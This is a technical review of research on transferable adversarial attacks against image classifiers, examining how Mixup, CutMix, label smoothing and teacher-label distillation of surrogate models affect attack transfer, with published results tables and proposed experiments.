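This explanation is a conjecture, and it has two problems. AutoAttack also uses cross-entropy, and its second loss may rarely be used if it is applied only to images on which the first run failed. The conjecture also doesn't explain the ImageNette result, where transfer from surrogates trained with the mildest label smoothing fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

The attack's success on the surrogate itself would help narrow this down, but Zhang and colleagues published only its correlation with transfer across all their surrogates, which was close to zero. We therefore don't know whether PGD failed to fool the Mixup surrogate on some images or fooled it on nearly all of them with perturbations that didn't transfer. The second seems more likely, since PGD fools networks trained on mixed images at least as easily as comparable networks trained on unmixed images. Running each of AutoAttack's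 parts separately on the released models and recording the size of the perturbations would settle most of these questions.

### Mixing images while crafting

Before settling on Admix, Wang and colleagues tried crafting adversarial examples with standard Mixup, blending both images and labels in each round of a momentum attack on an ordinary Inception-v3 surrogate. Success on the surrogate dropped from 100% to 71.8%. Transfer rose only slightly, from 43.6% to 44.2% against Inception-v4 and from 35.7% to 39.0% against a 101-layer ResNet.

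Blending the image evenly with another may weaken the attack for two reasons. The blend contains too much of the other image, so the gradient partly reflects the wrong picture. The blended label also gives the attack an unwanted goal. If the attacker perturbs a cat photograph and blends in a dog, raising the loss on the dog label pushes the image away from "dog", which may be the easiest wrong answer to reach.

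Admix therefore adds only a little of the other image and keeps the original label:

x̃ = γ(x + ηx′)

Here x is the image under attack, x′ is an image from another class, η is 0.2, and γ takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. If a pixel is 200 in x and 100 in x′, then x + ηx′ is 220, and the pixel is 220, 110, 55, 27.5 and 13.75 in the five scaled copies. The attack makes five copies for each of three added images, averages the 15 gradients, and moves x along the average.

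With the Inception-v3 surrogate, Admix had a success rate of 82.6% against Inception-v4, 75.2% against the ResNet and 100% against the surrogate itself. Much of the gain in transfer comes from the darkened copies. An earlier method that uses the copies without adding other images reached 69.4% against Inception-v4 and 62.7% against the ResNet, so the added images account for about 13 points against each.

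Wang and Yin (2023), in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, argued that Admix holds back too much. Their method, MIST, blends the images as Mixup does, with λ between 0.2 and 0.8. The loss on a blend with mixed labels splits into two parts:

ℓ(x̃, ỹ) = λℓ(x̃, y) + (1 − λ)ℓ(x̃, y′)

MIST uses only the first part to perturb x and uses the second to perturb x′, so one pass of the blend through the network is enough for two attacks. It also shifts the added image by a random amount and averages the gradient over 30 blends.

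These are the average success rates against seven other networks, with perturbations crafted on a ResNet18:

| Crafting method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Momentum attack alone | 48.4% |
| Admix without the darkened copies | 56.3% |
| MIST without the random shift | 71.8% |
| MIST | 83.4% |

Part of MIST's lead over Admix may come from averaging over 30 blends, since Admix normally uses three added images.

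### Points where several decision boundaries meet

Wang and Yin hypothesize that mixing helps because accurate models trained on the same data have similar but not identical decision boundaries. If so, a perturbed image near the boundary between two wrong classes should transfer well, because a slightly different model will still choose one of those two over the correct class.

For example, suppose that the surrogate scores two perturbed cat photographs as follows:

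| Perturbed image | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both images fool the surrogate by one point. If the target model's scores match the surrogate's except that its dog scores are 1.5 lower, the target correctly classifies the first image as a cat but mistakes the second for a fox, because fox also outscores cat in that image. The second image's advantage applies to untargeted attacks, since a targeted attack on "dog" would fail with either image.

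The evidence for the hypothesis comes from a toy problem with three classes in two dimensions and linear classifiers. In plots of the attacks' paths, Admix ends closer to the boundary between the two wrong classes than a plain momentum attack does, and MIST ends closer still. On ImageNet, Wang and Yin measured transfer but not where the perturbed images lie relative to the boundaries, so the gains there are better evidence that the method works than that the hypothesis explains why.

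One of their own tests also complicates the argument that neither image should dominate. They narrowed the range of λ from both ends and measured success from the ResNet18 surrogate, without the random shift:

| Range of λ | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 95.4% | 54.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 94.9% | 54.3% |
| Always 0.5 | 91.8% | 47.2% |

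Exactly even blends did worst. Variety among the blends also seems to matter, perhaps because averaging over different blends cancels features specific to any one of them.

### Why these gains don't contradict the harm from mixed training

Mixup training changes the surrogate's gradient on every image, even unmixed ones. Admix and MIST instead average an ordinary surrogate's gradient over several blends near the original image. If that gradient combines a direction shared with other models and components specific to the surrogate, averaging can cancel some of the specific components, but it can't restore a shared direction that the surrogate never learned.

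An attack that works well on a standard surrogate may improve transfer less on one trained on blended images. Mixup encourages a network to change its predictions linearly between images, so its gradients at different blends may be similar, leaving less noise for averaging to cancel. The gradients may instead be noisier, in which case averaging would help more. Testing this would require running a plain attack and Admix on both a standard and a Mixup surrogate of the same architecture. The Admix and MIST experiments don't include such a pair of surrogates.

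### Random resizing and the surrogate's training

Whether an augmented attack helps can depend on how the surrogate was trained. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested a common addition to transfer attacks, randomly resizing and padding the image in each round. They used a momentum attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Averaged over four targets, the addition raised success from 44.0% to 58.6% with a standard ResNet50 surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one.

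Against a Swin transformer, resizing raised transfer by 13.0 points for the standard ResNet50 but lowered it by 5.5 points for one trained on very small perturbations (a budget of 0.5/255). The largest drop was 12.5 points, at a training budget of 2/255. Against a second target, resizing had almost no effect near the smallest training budgets, so the exact budget at which it starts to reduce transfer is uncertain.

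Jiang and Chen explain this as a trade between noise and bias. Suppose that the direction that transfers is (1, 0), and that resizing tilts every gradient by (0, 0.5) on average:

| Surrogate | Plain gradient | Cosine with (1, 0) | Two resized gradients | Their average | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | (1, 2) | 0.45 | (1, 2.5) and (1, −1.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 |
| Steady | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.4) | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 |

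The noisy surrogate gains more from averaging than it loses from the tilt, while the steady one has almost no noise to remove. The measurements mostly fit this explanation. Averaging 20 resized gradients gave less noise than a single plain gradient on all six standard surrogates, and more on eight of nine adversarially trained ones. The ninth, trained with a budget of 8/255, had noisy gradients like a standard surrogate's but still lost 6.6 points with resizing, so noise doesn't fully explain the results.

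Adding resizing to Admix had the same effect on a smaller scale, gaining 1.7 points on the standard surrogate and losing 3.2 on the adversarially trained one. Admix alone beat the plain momentum attack by about two points on both surrogates, so the reversal may be specific to resizing.

Jiang and Chen compare standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones, but they don't compare surrogates trained with and without mixed images. Their standard Swin and ConvNeXt surrogates may still have been trained on mixed images, because the usual training recipes for these networks include both Mixup and CutMix. Resizing raised success by 23.3 points with the Swin surrogate and 16.2 with the ConvNeXt, compared with about 14 for a DenseNet121 and 10 for an InceptionV3. The architectures differ too, so this is only weak evidence that resizing helps surrogates trained on mixed images.

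Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct test, though again without an unmixed control. They combined momentum with random resizing on two vision transformers fine-tuned with Mixup and another augmentation, and on versions trained from scratch with SAM instead. These are the averages over six convolutional ImageNet targets at 16/255:

| Surrogate | PGD | Momentum and resizing |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Mixup | 38.9% | 66.9% |
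| ViT-B/16, SAM | 60.6% | 88.0% |
| ViT-B/32, Mixup | 39.3% | 65.8% |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 55.0% | 73.3% |

The stronger attack greatly improved transfer from the Mixup-trained transformers. Their gap to the SAM versions stayed almost the same for the first architecture and roughly halved for the second. The same study has matched standard and mixed surrogates on CIFAR-10, but it tried momentum and resizing only on the standard and SAM-type ones. The ImageNet results from Yang and colleagues can't provide the missing comparison, because they come from a single combined attack.

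## Do the mixed images or their labels cause the loss?

The labels seem to cause most of the loss. Yang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet18 surrogates on ImageNet using CutMix images with two kinds of label. When an already trained network labelled the images, attacks on nine targets succeeded 78.3% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% for the usual area-based labels and 60.4% for the standard surrogate. So training on mixed images can produce a better surrogate than ordinary training if the labels suit the images.

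It is less clear why the new labels help. They describe each image in more detail than area labels do, but they also make the surrogate depend on another network and may make the surrogate smoother. The published measurements don't separate these effects for mixed images.

### Labels from a trained teacher

The method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student is the surrogate. It starts from random weights, and each training step works as follows:

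1. Mix the training image, for example with CutMix.
2. Run the mixed image through the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and record its probability q(k) for every class k.
3. Run the same image through the surrogate to get its probabilities p(k).
4. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over all classes.

This loss doesn't use the true labels of the two images. Ordinary CutMix uses the same formula but sets q to λ for one image's class, 1 − λ for the other's and zero for the rest. By default, the teacher is a standard network with the same architecture as the surrogate.

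Suppose CutMix covers 30% of a cat photograph with a rectangle from a dog photograph, and the rectangle shows mostly lawn and a bit of tail. With invented but plausible probabilities, the two labels would compare like this:

| Class | Area label | Teacher's label | Surrogate's current output | Push from area label | Push from teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.10 |
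| Dog | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Deer | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The push is the label minus the current output, and it gives the direction in which this loss moves each class's score. The area label raises the dog score, although the picture contains hardly any dog, and pushes the output for every other animal towards zero. The teacher's label lowers the dog score and barely changes the scores of the other animals.

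### How much the teacher's labels help

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the one-step FGSM attack with a budget of 16/255. These are the success rates for three surrogate architectures, each with a teacher of its own architecture:

| Surrogate | Target | Standard | Teacher labels, unmixed images | Teacher labels, CutMix images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | 73.0% | 74.1% | 90.7% |
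| ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 70.0% | 68.2% | 87.8% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | 45.2% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | 65.1% | 65.5% | 88.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet18 | 38.2% | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | DenseNet121 | 60.6% | 59.7% | 85.7% |

Teacher labels without CutMix changed success by between −1.8 and +3.1 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test images. CutMix with teacher labels raised success by 17.7 to 27.0 points. This experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels because it has no surrogate trained on CutMix images with area labels. The ImageNet experiment can, because it includes CutMix surrogates trained with area labels and with teacher labels, though only for ResNet18.

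The ImageNet gains were also large for a DenseNet121 surrogate. With the TI-DI-MI-TG attack, its average attack success rate over the nine targets rose from 60.0% to 79.6%. MobileNetV2 had a smaller gain, from 50.9% to 60.8%. With FGSM, the ResNet18 surrogate's success rate against Inception-v3 also rose, from 47.3% to 56.3%.

With teacher-supplied labels on ImageNet, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout all increased transfer more than unmixed images did. The paper plots this comparison without giving the numbers. Cutout masked 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of a standard 224-by-224 training image, and added no second class. Blending classes is therefore not essential to the gain, and it may be enough that the teacher labels an image it hasn't already fitted.

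Mixing added less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that their CIFAR-10 teacher's outputs are nearly one-hot, so the student learns little from unmixed images, whereas an ImageNet teacher's labels are useful even without mixing.

The pattern in face recognition was the same as on ImageNet. The attacks used a surrogate trained to identify people, and perturbed photographs so that a face verification model would no longer match them to other photographs of the same person. Against ArcFace, a widely used model, they succeeded 77.4% of the time with the standard surrogate, 84.2% with teacher labels and 90.3% with teacher-labelled CutMix.

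### What is in a teacher's label?

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to "dark knowledge", an established term for the information in a teacher's smaller probabilities. A photograph of a papillon, a small dog, has features in common with other breeds and may also show a pillow or a car. A one-hot label ignores this, so a network can reach high accuracy without learning what the image has in common with other classes. Yang and colleagues argue that a surrogate that learns this will respond to images more like other networks do. Standard CutMix labels are only slightly better than one-hot labels, since they give zero probability to all but two classes.

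The theory explains why teacher labels needed mixing to work on CIFAR-10. It also fits an ImageNet experiment in which surrogates were trained on unmixed images with a weighted average of the teacher's label and the one-hot label. Transfer rose with the teacher's weight and was highest when the teacher's label was used alone.

But the paper's own plot of teacher confidence suggests that replacing area labels with the teacher's makes most of them harder rather than softer. For 50,000 CutMix images from CIFAR-10, the distribution of the teacher's highest probability clearly differs from that for unmixed images in only about 40% of cases. For the rest, the teacher is still nearly certain of one class. With area labels, the larger weight is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so only one label in ten gives its main class more than 95% (ignoring pairs from the same class).

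Area labels may reduce transfer by training the surrogate to be uncertain about images that plainly show one thing. The 30% dog label above has the same average effect as labeling the picture a dog three times in ten, whatever the rectangle contains. Removing this uncertainty could bring a mixed surrogate's transfer back to the standard level. It wouldn't obviously raise transfer 18 points higher, so the teacher must contribute something more, whether through the smaller probabilities or in some other way.

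A direct test would keep the teacher's highest probability for each mixed image and shuffle the remaining probabilities among the other classes. The labels would be as confident as before but would no longer show which other classes the image resembles. If this information, known as dark knowledge, helps transfer, shuffling should reduce transfer.

Some evidence suggests that softer teacher labels are not better in themselves. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, distilled a ResNet50 and a DenseNet161 into ResNet18 surrogates on unmixed CIFAR-10 images. They softened some of the labels by dividing the teachers' scores by a "temperature" of 5 before converting them to probabilities, which keeps the classes in the same order but gives more weight to the unlikely ones. Attack success against a GoogLeNet target was lower with the softened labels in all 24 comparisons,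 in one case falling from 94% to 85% for PGD. This suggests that the information labels give about unlikely classes is not all that matters.

Pradhan and colleagues' results on one-hot labels also differ from those on ImageNet. Giving the one-hot label 30% of the weight sometimes raised transfer and sometimes lowered it. However, the study is small, and they trained each surrogate with two seeds and reported only the more accurate one. Their perturbations were also large enough that most PGD success rates were near 90%, which leaves little room for differences.

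### Does the surrogate just become like its teacher?

The default teacher, a standard network, was trained without mixing, as were the targets. Distillation might simply pull the surrogate's gradients back towards those of standard networks, reversing the change in direction that Mixup and CutMix normally cause.

Copying the teacher can't be the whole explanation. A perfect copy of the ResNet18 teacher would transfer exactly as well as the teacher does, at 60.4%, yet its student reached 78.3%. Nor do the best teachers have to be good surrogates themselves. These are the average ImageNet success rates that Yang and colleagues obtained with teacher-labelled CutMix when they varied the teacher:

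| Surrogate | ResNet18 teacher | DenseNet121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 78.3% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 90.2% | 79.6% | 87.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.2% | 59.6% | 60.8% |

MobileNetV2 was the weakest of the three standard surrogates but the best teacher for ResNet18. DenseNet121 was the worst teacher for all three surrogates, although it was almost as good a standard surrogate as ResNet18.

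Distilled students inherit some of their teacher's weaknesses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) crafted perturbed ImageNet images on a ResNet50 teacher and kept those that fooled it. These images fooled an independently trained ResNet18 44.2% of the time and distilled ResNet18 students 48% to 52% of the time. This attack goes from teacher to student, but cosine similarity is symmetric, so a closer match should help an attacker in either direction.

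The effect was specific to the teacher. When Ojha and colleagues crafted the adversarial images on an unrelated network, the images fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation makes a student more like standard networks in general. But their training images were unmixed, so the idea could still be right for teacher-labelled CutMix.

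A more promising version of this explanation is that the student learns mainly what the two networks have in common. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) took this view and fine-tuned an already trained surrogate for one epoch to match the probabilities of a second network, the teacher, again on unmixed images. With a ResNet50 surrogate and a ResNet18 teacher, the success rate of PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255 against DenseNet121 rose from 50.6% to 78.5%.

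In a separate test on the same target, they also compared attacking the fine-tuned ResNet50 alone with attacking the original ResNet50 and the ResNet18 together. The first succeeded 92.5% of the time and the second 85.4%. Fine-tuning therefore gave the surrogate a benefit that simply combining the two networks didn't provide.

Ma and colleagues made the measurements that are missing for teacher-labelled CutMix. The cosine between the surrogate's and teacher's input gradients rose from 0.043 to 0.096. The surrogate also became much smoother, as the dominant eigenvalue of its loss Hessian on clean images fell from 4.16 to 1.25. Both changes should help transfer, but they happened together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The cosine was also measured only against the teacher, and it would have to rise against DenseNet121 too to explain the attack's success on that model.

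Another way to test the gradient explanation is to change the gradients directly. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*, a different team, distilled several teachers into one surrogate and added a second term to the loss:

‖∇ℓ(surrogate) − d‖²

The vector d is the sum of the teachers' input gradients, after a step that removes conflicts between them. Someone could add this term while training on CutMix images with ordinary area labels. If transfer recovered with the labels unchanged, poorly aimed gradients would be the more immediate cause of the lost transfer.

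### Label smoothing and other soft labels

The teacher's soft labels might also help by making the surrogate smoother. Label smoothing is a good test of this explanation because it softens the labels without mixing images or using a teacher. It made the surrogates of Zhang and colleagues smoother but reduced transfer. On CIFAR-10, average PGD success over four targets at 8/255 fell from 81.1% with the standard surrogate to 50.4% at the mildest smoothing setting, which moves 10% of each label to the wrong classes, and 52.9% at the strongest, which moves 50%.

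Targeted attacks suffered more. Against ResNet50, their success rate fell from 39.4% to 9.9% at the mildest setting and 13.5% at the strongest.

Changing the labels is therefore enough to cause a large loss of transfer, even when every training image is an ordinary photograph. Giving probability to more classes in a label also doesn't improve transfer by itself. A smoothed label gives some probability to every class, but the wrong classes get the same shares whether the photograph shows a cat or a truck.

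Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used much the same contrast as a control for distillation. For each student, they trained a second one whose teacher always gave every class the same probability, which amounts to label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, the students with this uninformative teacher were the most accurate. Higher accuracy after distillation is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned much from its teacher.

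Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that students learned little from a teacher that had fitted its training images almost perfectly. The student disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images, and a network trained without the teacher disagreed with it on 15.3%. When they added strong image augmentation to the training, which made the teacher's predictions less certain, the student disagreed on 13.6% and the other network on 19.6%. This supports the argument that teacher labels need mixing to be useful on CIFAR-10, though here the teacher had trained on augmented images too. They compared predictions on ordinary test images and did not run transfer attacks on these students.

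Extra training is the least likely explanation for the gain. Yang and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 surrogates for 200 epochs, and the distilled ones started from random weights rather than the teacher's. Surrogates trained on unmixed images with the same teacher's labels barely improved. Extra epochs might still matter in the fine-tuning experiments, but there the result depended heavily on the teacher, and some teachers reduced transfer.

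Separating the remaining explanations would take surrogates of one architecture trained on the same CutMix images with different labels. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Possible cause of the gain | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Information about many classes | Shuffling the teacher's smaller probabilities removes the gain |
| Gradients closer to those of standard networks | The cosine rises against targets that did not act as the teacher, and success rises with it |
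| A smoother surrogate | Uninformative labels with the teacher's level of confidence work equally well |

Yang and colleagues did not measure gradient similarity or smoothness, and the later distillation studies trained their student models without mixed images. The label-smoothing results are evidence against the third explanation, but they are inconclusive because label smoothing also lowered gradient similarity.

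### What the labels leave unexplained

Labels can't explain why CutMix surrogates transfer worse than Mixup ones, because in the 2023 experiments by Zhang and colleagues the two methods' labels were statistically identical and only the images differed. Pasting a rectangle must do some harm that blending doesn't, perhaps because the area label describes a pasted image less accurately. A blend contains a faint version of the whole second object, whereas a rectangle may miss the object.

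The amount of label softening also predicts the loss of transfer poorly. At a mixing probability of 0.9, CutMix moves about a fifth of the label away from its main class on average, and untargeted success fell by 62 points. The strongest label smoothing moves half of the label, but success fell by 28 points. Increasing the smoothing from 10% to 50% did not harm transfer further on average, while increasing the mixing probability harmed it a great deal.

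It is also unclear whether a teacher trained on mixed images would cause its student to lose adversarial transfer. Some results from Ma and colleagues suggest it might. Fine-tuning their ResNet50 surrogate to match another ResNet50 raised attack success against DenseNet121 by 9.0 points, but matching a vision transformer lowered it by 12.8 points. They trained the transformer with Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, and the ResNet50 teacher with none of these. They attribute the drop to the different features that transformers and convolutional networks learn. This is plausible, since Ojha and colleagues also found that a convolutional student inherited little from a transformer. Testing a convolutional teacher trained on mixed images would show whether the training matters too.

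## Does transfer return when the target was trained the same way?

Transfer returns only in part when the target was trained the same way as the surrogate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, images perturbed on a Mixup surrogate fooled a Mixup target 54.4% of the time, and images perturbed on a CutMix surrogate fooled a CutMix target 54.6% of the time. Both rates are probably higher than the same surrogates reached against a standard target. But images perturbed on a standard surrogate fooled the Mixup target 69.3% of the time and the CutMix target 79.5% of the time.

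Under the distribution-shift hypothesis, transfer falls because the surrogate learned from mixed images and the target did not. Zhang and colleagues note in their slides that this explanation assumes a target trained on unchanged data. If the mismatch were the whole problem, training both models with the same mixing should restore transfer. The common assumption that similar networks have similar weaknesses also suggests that transfer should return. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) relies on this assumption to measure how similar two networks are by the transfer rate between them.

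### Alignment recovers for Mixup but hardly for CutMix

Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the input gradients of ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10. The surrogate and target always have different architectures, so a matched pair shares only its training method.

| Surrogate | Standard target | Mixup target | CutMix target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
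| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.160 | 0.026 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.064 |

The Mixup results support the mismatch hypothesis. Matching the training raises the cosine from 0.038 to 0.160, slightly above the value for two standard networks. For CutMix, matching raises it only from 0.056 to 0.064, less than half the value for two standard networks. A mismatch can't explain the low cosine between two CutMix networks, because both were trained the same way.

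A simple model suggests what may be different about CutMix. Suppose that every network's gradient, scaled to length 1, is

g = √a · u + √(1 − a) · n

where u is a direction shared by all networks with the same training, n is a direction peculiar to one network, and a is the shared part of the squared length. If the peculiar directions are perpendicular to each other and to everything shared, two networks with the same training have a cosine of exactly a. The shared part is then 14.1% for standard networks, 16.0% for Mixup and 6.4% for CutMix.

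The model can also be used to estimate how closely the shared directions align under different training methods. Dividing the cosine between two differently trained networks by √(a · a′), where a and a′ are their shared parts, gives about 0.24 for Mixup and standard training. For CutMix and standard training, it gives 0.38 or 0.59, depending on which is the surrogate. This suggests that Mixup networks share a new direction, while CutMix networks keep more of the standard one but also have large components unique to each network. The estimate is rough because it assumes that ResNet18 and VGG16 have equal shared parts. If it is right, averaging gradients over several CutMix surrogates should help an attacker against a standard target more than averaging over several Mixup surrogates, which could be tested.

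Zhang and colleagues responded to these results with a weaker hypothesis, that a surrogate trained on unchanged data aligns better on average over the targets an attacker might meet. They gave each surrogate a point for every kind of target with which it aligned better than the standard surrogate, and subtracted a point for every kind with which it aligned worse. The Mixup and CutMix surrogates both scored −4 over six kinds of target, because each aligned better than the standard surrogate only with targets trained the same way as itself.

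The average depends on how likely each kind of target is. Going by the cosine alone, an attacker who knew that the target was either standard or trained with Mixup would choose the Mixup surrogate once the chance of a Mixup target exceeded about 46%. But judged by success rates, the standard surrogate is the better choice whatever the odds.

### Transfer stays below the standard surrogate's

The next table compares the standard surrogate with the matched surrogate, which was trained the same way as the target. Each cell lists the standard surrogate's result first and the matched surrogate's second.

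| Training of the VGG16 target | Cosine | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.038 → 0.160 | 69.25% → 54.43% | 37.46% → 15.81% |
| CutMix | 0.056 → 0.064 | 79.49% → 54.57% | 42.42% → 14.20% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 → 0.022 | 72.34% → 46.66% | 34.62% → 11.90% |
| Cutout | 0.135 → 0.140 | 76.33% → 79.11% | 38.80% → 32.91% |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.131 → 0.178 | 51.33% → 76.96% | 20.18% → 43.01% |

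Matching the surrogate's training to the target's raised the cosine similarity in every row, but it lowered untargeted success by 15 percentage points for Mixup and 25 for CutMix. The drop was again larger for targeted attacks. The matched surrogate had 58% fewer targeted successes than the standard surrogate against the Mixup target and 67% fewer against the CutMix target.

Zhang and colleagues state neither the perturbation budget nor the mixing probability behind these rates. The budget was probably 8/255, the only one at which their standard surrogate's success against a standard VGG16 (71.4%) is close to the 69% to 79% that it reached against the four targets trained with augmentation. The targeted rates point to the same budget. The mixing probability is harder to infer, and it affects how much transfer the matching restored:

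| Surrogate | Deficit against a standard target, mixing probability 0.1 | Same, mixing probability 0.9 | Deficit against a matched target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 22.3 points | 43.8 points | 14.8 points |
| CutMix | 33.8 points | 55.7 points | 24.9 points |

*The deficit is the standard surrogate's untargeted success minus the mixed surrogate's, against the same VGG16 target. The first two columns use 8/255.*

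If the budget was 8/255, matching therefore closed between a quarter and two thirds of the gap. The rates for matched pairs have no error bars, but in the main results for VGG16 at that budget, the error bars were 3.5 points for the standard surrogate and at most 2.2 for the mixed ones. The remaining deficits of 15 and 25 points are therefore unlikely to be chance.

Matching the surrogate's training to the target's can work very well with other methods. When both models had mild adversarial training, success rose by 26 points, and with a stronger version it rose from 22.5% to 69.6%. With Cutout, matching helped slightly in untargeted attacks and hurt in targeted ones. Matched surrogates did much worse than the standard one only for the three methods that soften the labels, which fits the earlier evidence that softened labels cause much of the loss of transfer.

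These results also complicate the use of transfer as a measure of similarity. Hwang and colleagues calculate their similarity score from the images that both networks classify correctly, averaging the attack success rates in the two directions and taking the logarithm. Averaging hides the difference between a good surrogate and a bad one. Between a standard and a Mixup network on CIFAR-10, the success rate is 69.3% in one direction and 27.6% to 49.1% in the other. The average is roughly 48% to 59%, an approximation because the two directions come from different pairs of networks. Attacks between two Mixup networks succeed about 54% of the time, which falls within that range. It is therefore unclear from this measure whether a Mixup network is more similar to another Mixup network or to a standard one, although the gradient cosines differ by a factor of four.

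### Why better alignment might not help

The Mixup surrogate's cosine was 4.2 times as large as the standard surrogate's, so by the earlier linear estimate it should need only about a quarter of the budget to do as well, but it did worse with the same budget. Because both surrogates attacked the same target, this result can't be due to differences between targets in gradient size or decision margin.

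The cosine at the clean image also predicts transfer to these targets poorly for other surrogates in the study. A surrogate trained with SAM and a penalty on the score gradients had a cosine of only 0.073 with the Mixup target but fooled it 94.5% of the time. The standard surrogate had a cosine of 0.056 with the CutMix target. A surrogate trained with a penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights had a lower cosine, 0.043, but fooled that target more often, 86.9% of the time.

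One possibility is that the alignment disappears as the attack proceeds. If g(t) and h(t) are the surrogate's and target's gradients at round t and α is the step size, PGD raises the target's loss by roughly

Σ over t of α · sign(g(t)) · h(t)

The published cosine covers only the first round of the attack. Suppose each round contributes in proportion to its cosine and the attack lasts ten rounds. A surrogate that starts at 0.160 and loses half its cosine every round then accumulates 0.32, less than the 0.38 accumulated by one that stays at 0.038.

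The standard surrogate's cosine might even rise during the attack. If softened labels changed the direction of the target's gradient at the clean image, the effect may fade once the image has moved close to one wrong class, because that class could then dominate both networks' gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured cosines only on unperturbed images, so there is no direct evidence for either change.

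Curvature could explain why alignment fades. Zhang and colleagues argue that alignment at the starting point extends to a larger region only if the surrogate is smooth, and mixing mostly made their CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher. The surrogates that succeeded despite low cosines also fit this explanation, since gradient penalties and SAM generally made surrogates smoother, though penalties on the weights did so only slightly and unreliably.

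Label smoothing is a serious problem for this explanation. Its surrogates were smoother than standard ones, and the matched surrogate was also better aligned with its target, though only by a tiny amount. Zhang and colleagues consider smoothness and alignment the most important properties, and both changes should have helped the attacker, yet success fell by 26 points. Smoothness on training images may not carry over to the path of an attack, but the two properties as measured don't account for the result.

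Soft labels may also make the cross-entropy level off too early, causing the attack to fail on the surrogate itself. AutoAttack's partial recovery of transfer is weak evidence for this. Training the target the same way would not fix the problem, because the attack is computed on the surrogate. This would explain why all three soft-label methods did badly in matched pairs while adversarial training, which keeps one-hot labels, did well. It is still a conjecture, because the study reports neither AutoAttack results for matched pairs nor how often PGD fooled each of these surrogates.

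Recording both networks' losses and the cosine between their gradients at every round would help separate the explanations. If the surrogate's loss stops rising early, the problem is in the search, and an attack that increases the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct score should transfer better. If the surrogate's loss keeps rising while the target's does not, the two networks' gradients no longer point in similar directions. Curvature is then the likely cause if the surrogate's own gradient has also turned sharply since the first round.

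### Are mixed-image models harder targets?

The original Mixup paper claimed that they are. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two of them standard and one with Mixup. They crafted perturbations on the first standard network, with a budget of 4/255, and tested them on the other two. These are the error rates, with the direct attacks on each network for comparison:

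| Attack | Standard network | Mixup network |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Transfer, ten-step FGSM | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Direct, FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| Direct, ten-step FGSM | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The 16-point difference under the ten-step transfer attack is large, and clean accuracy explains little of it. The ResNet-101 networks in the same paper differed by about one point on unperturbed images. But Mixup gave almost no protection against the ten-step direct attack. The Mixup network's top-five error was 95.8%, slightly worse than the standard network's 93.4%.

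The experiment compares a standard target with one trained with Mixup. The standard target shared the surrogate's architecture, data and training method, so it may have been unusually easy to fool. The paper doesn't test a Mixup surrogate, so it doesn't show whether the Mixup target resists transfer in general or only transfer from standard networks.

Later measurements of CutMix targets found a much smaller advantage. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. Its two transfer attacks used PGD, one on a ResNet50 trained from a different random seed and the other on a ResNet152. The table gives the targets' accuracy, so higher numbers mean more resistance:

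| Images | Standard target | CutMix target |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD, crafted on another ResNet50 | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| PGD, crafted on a ResNet152 | 46.0% | 51.1% |
| FGSM, directly on the target | 14.3% | 40.9% |

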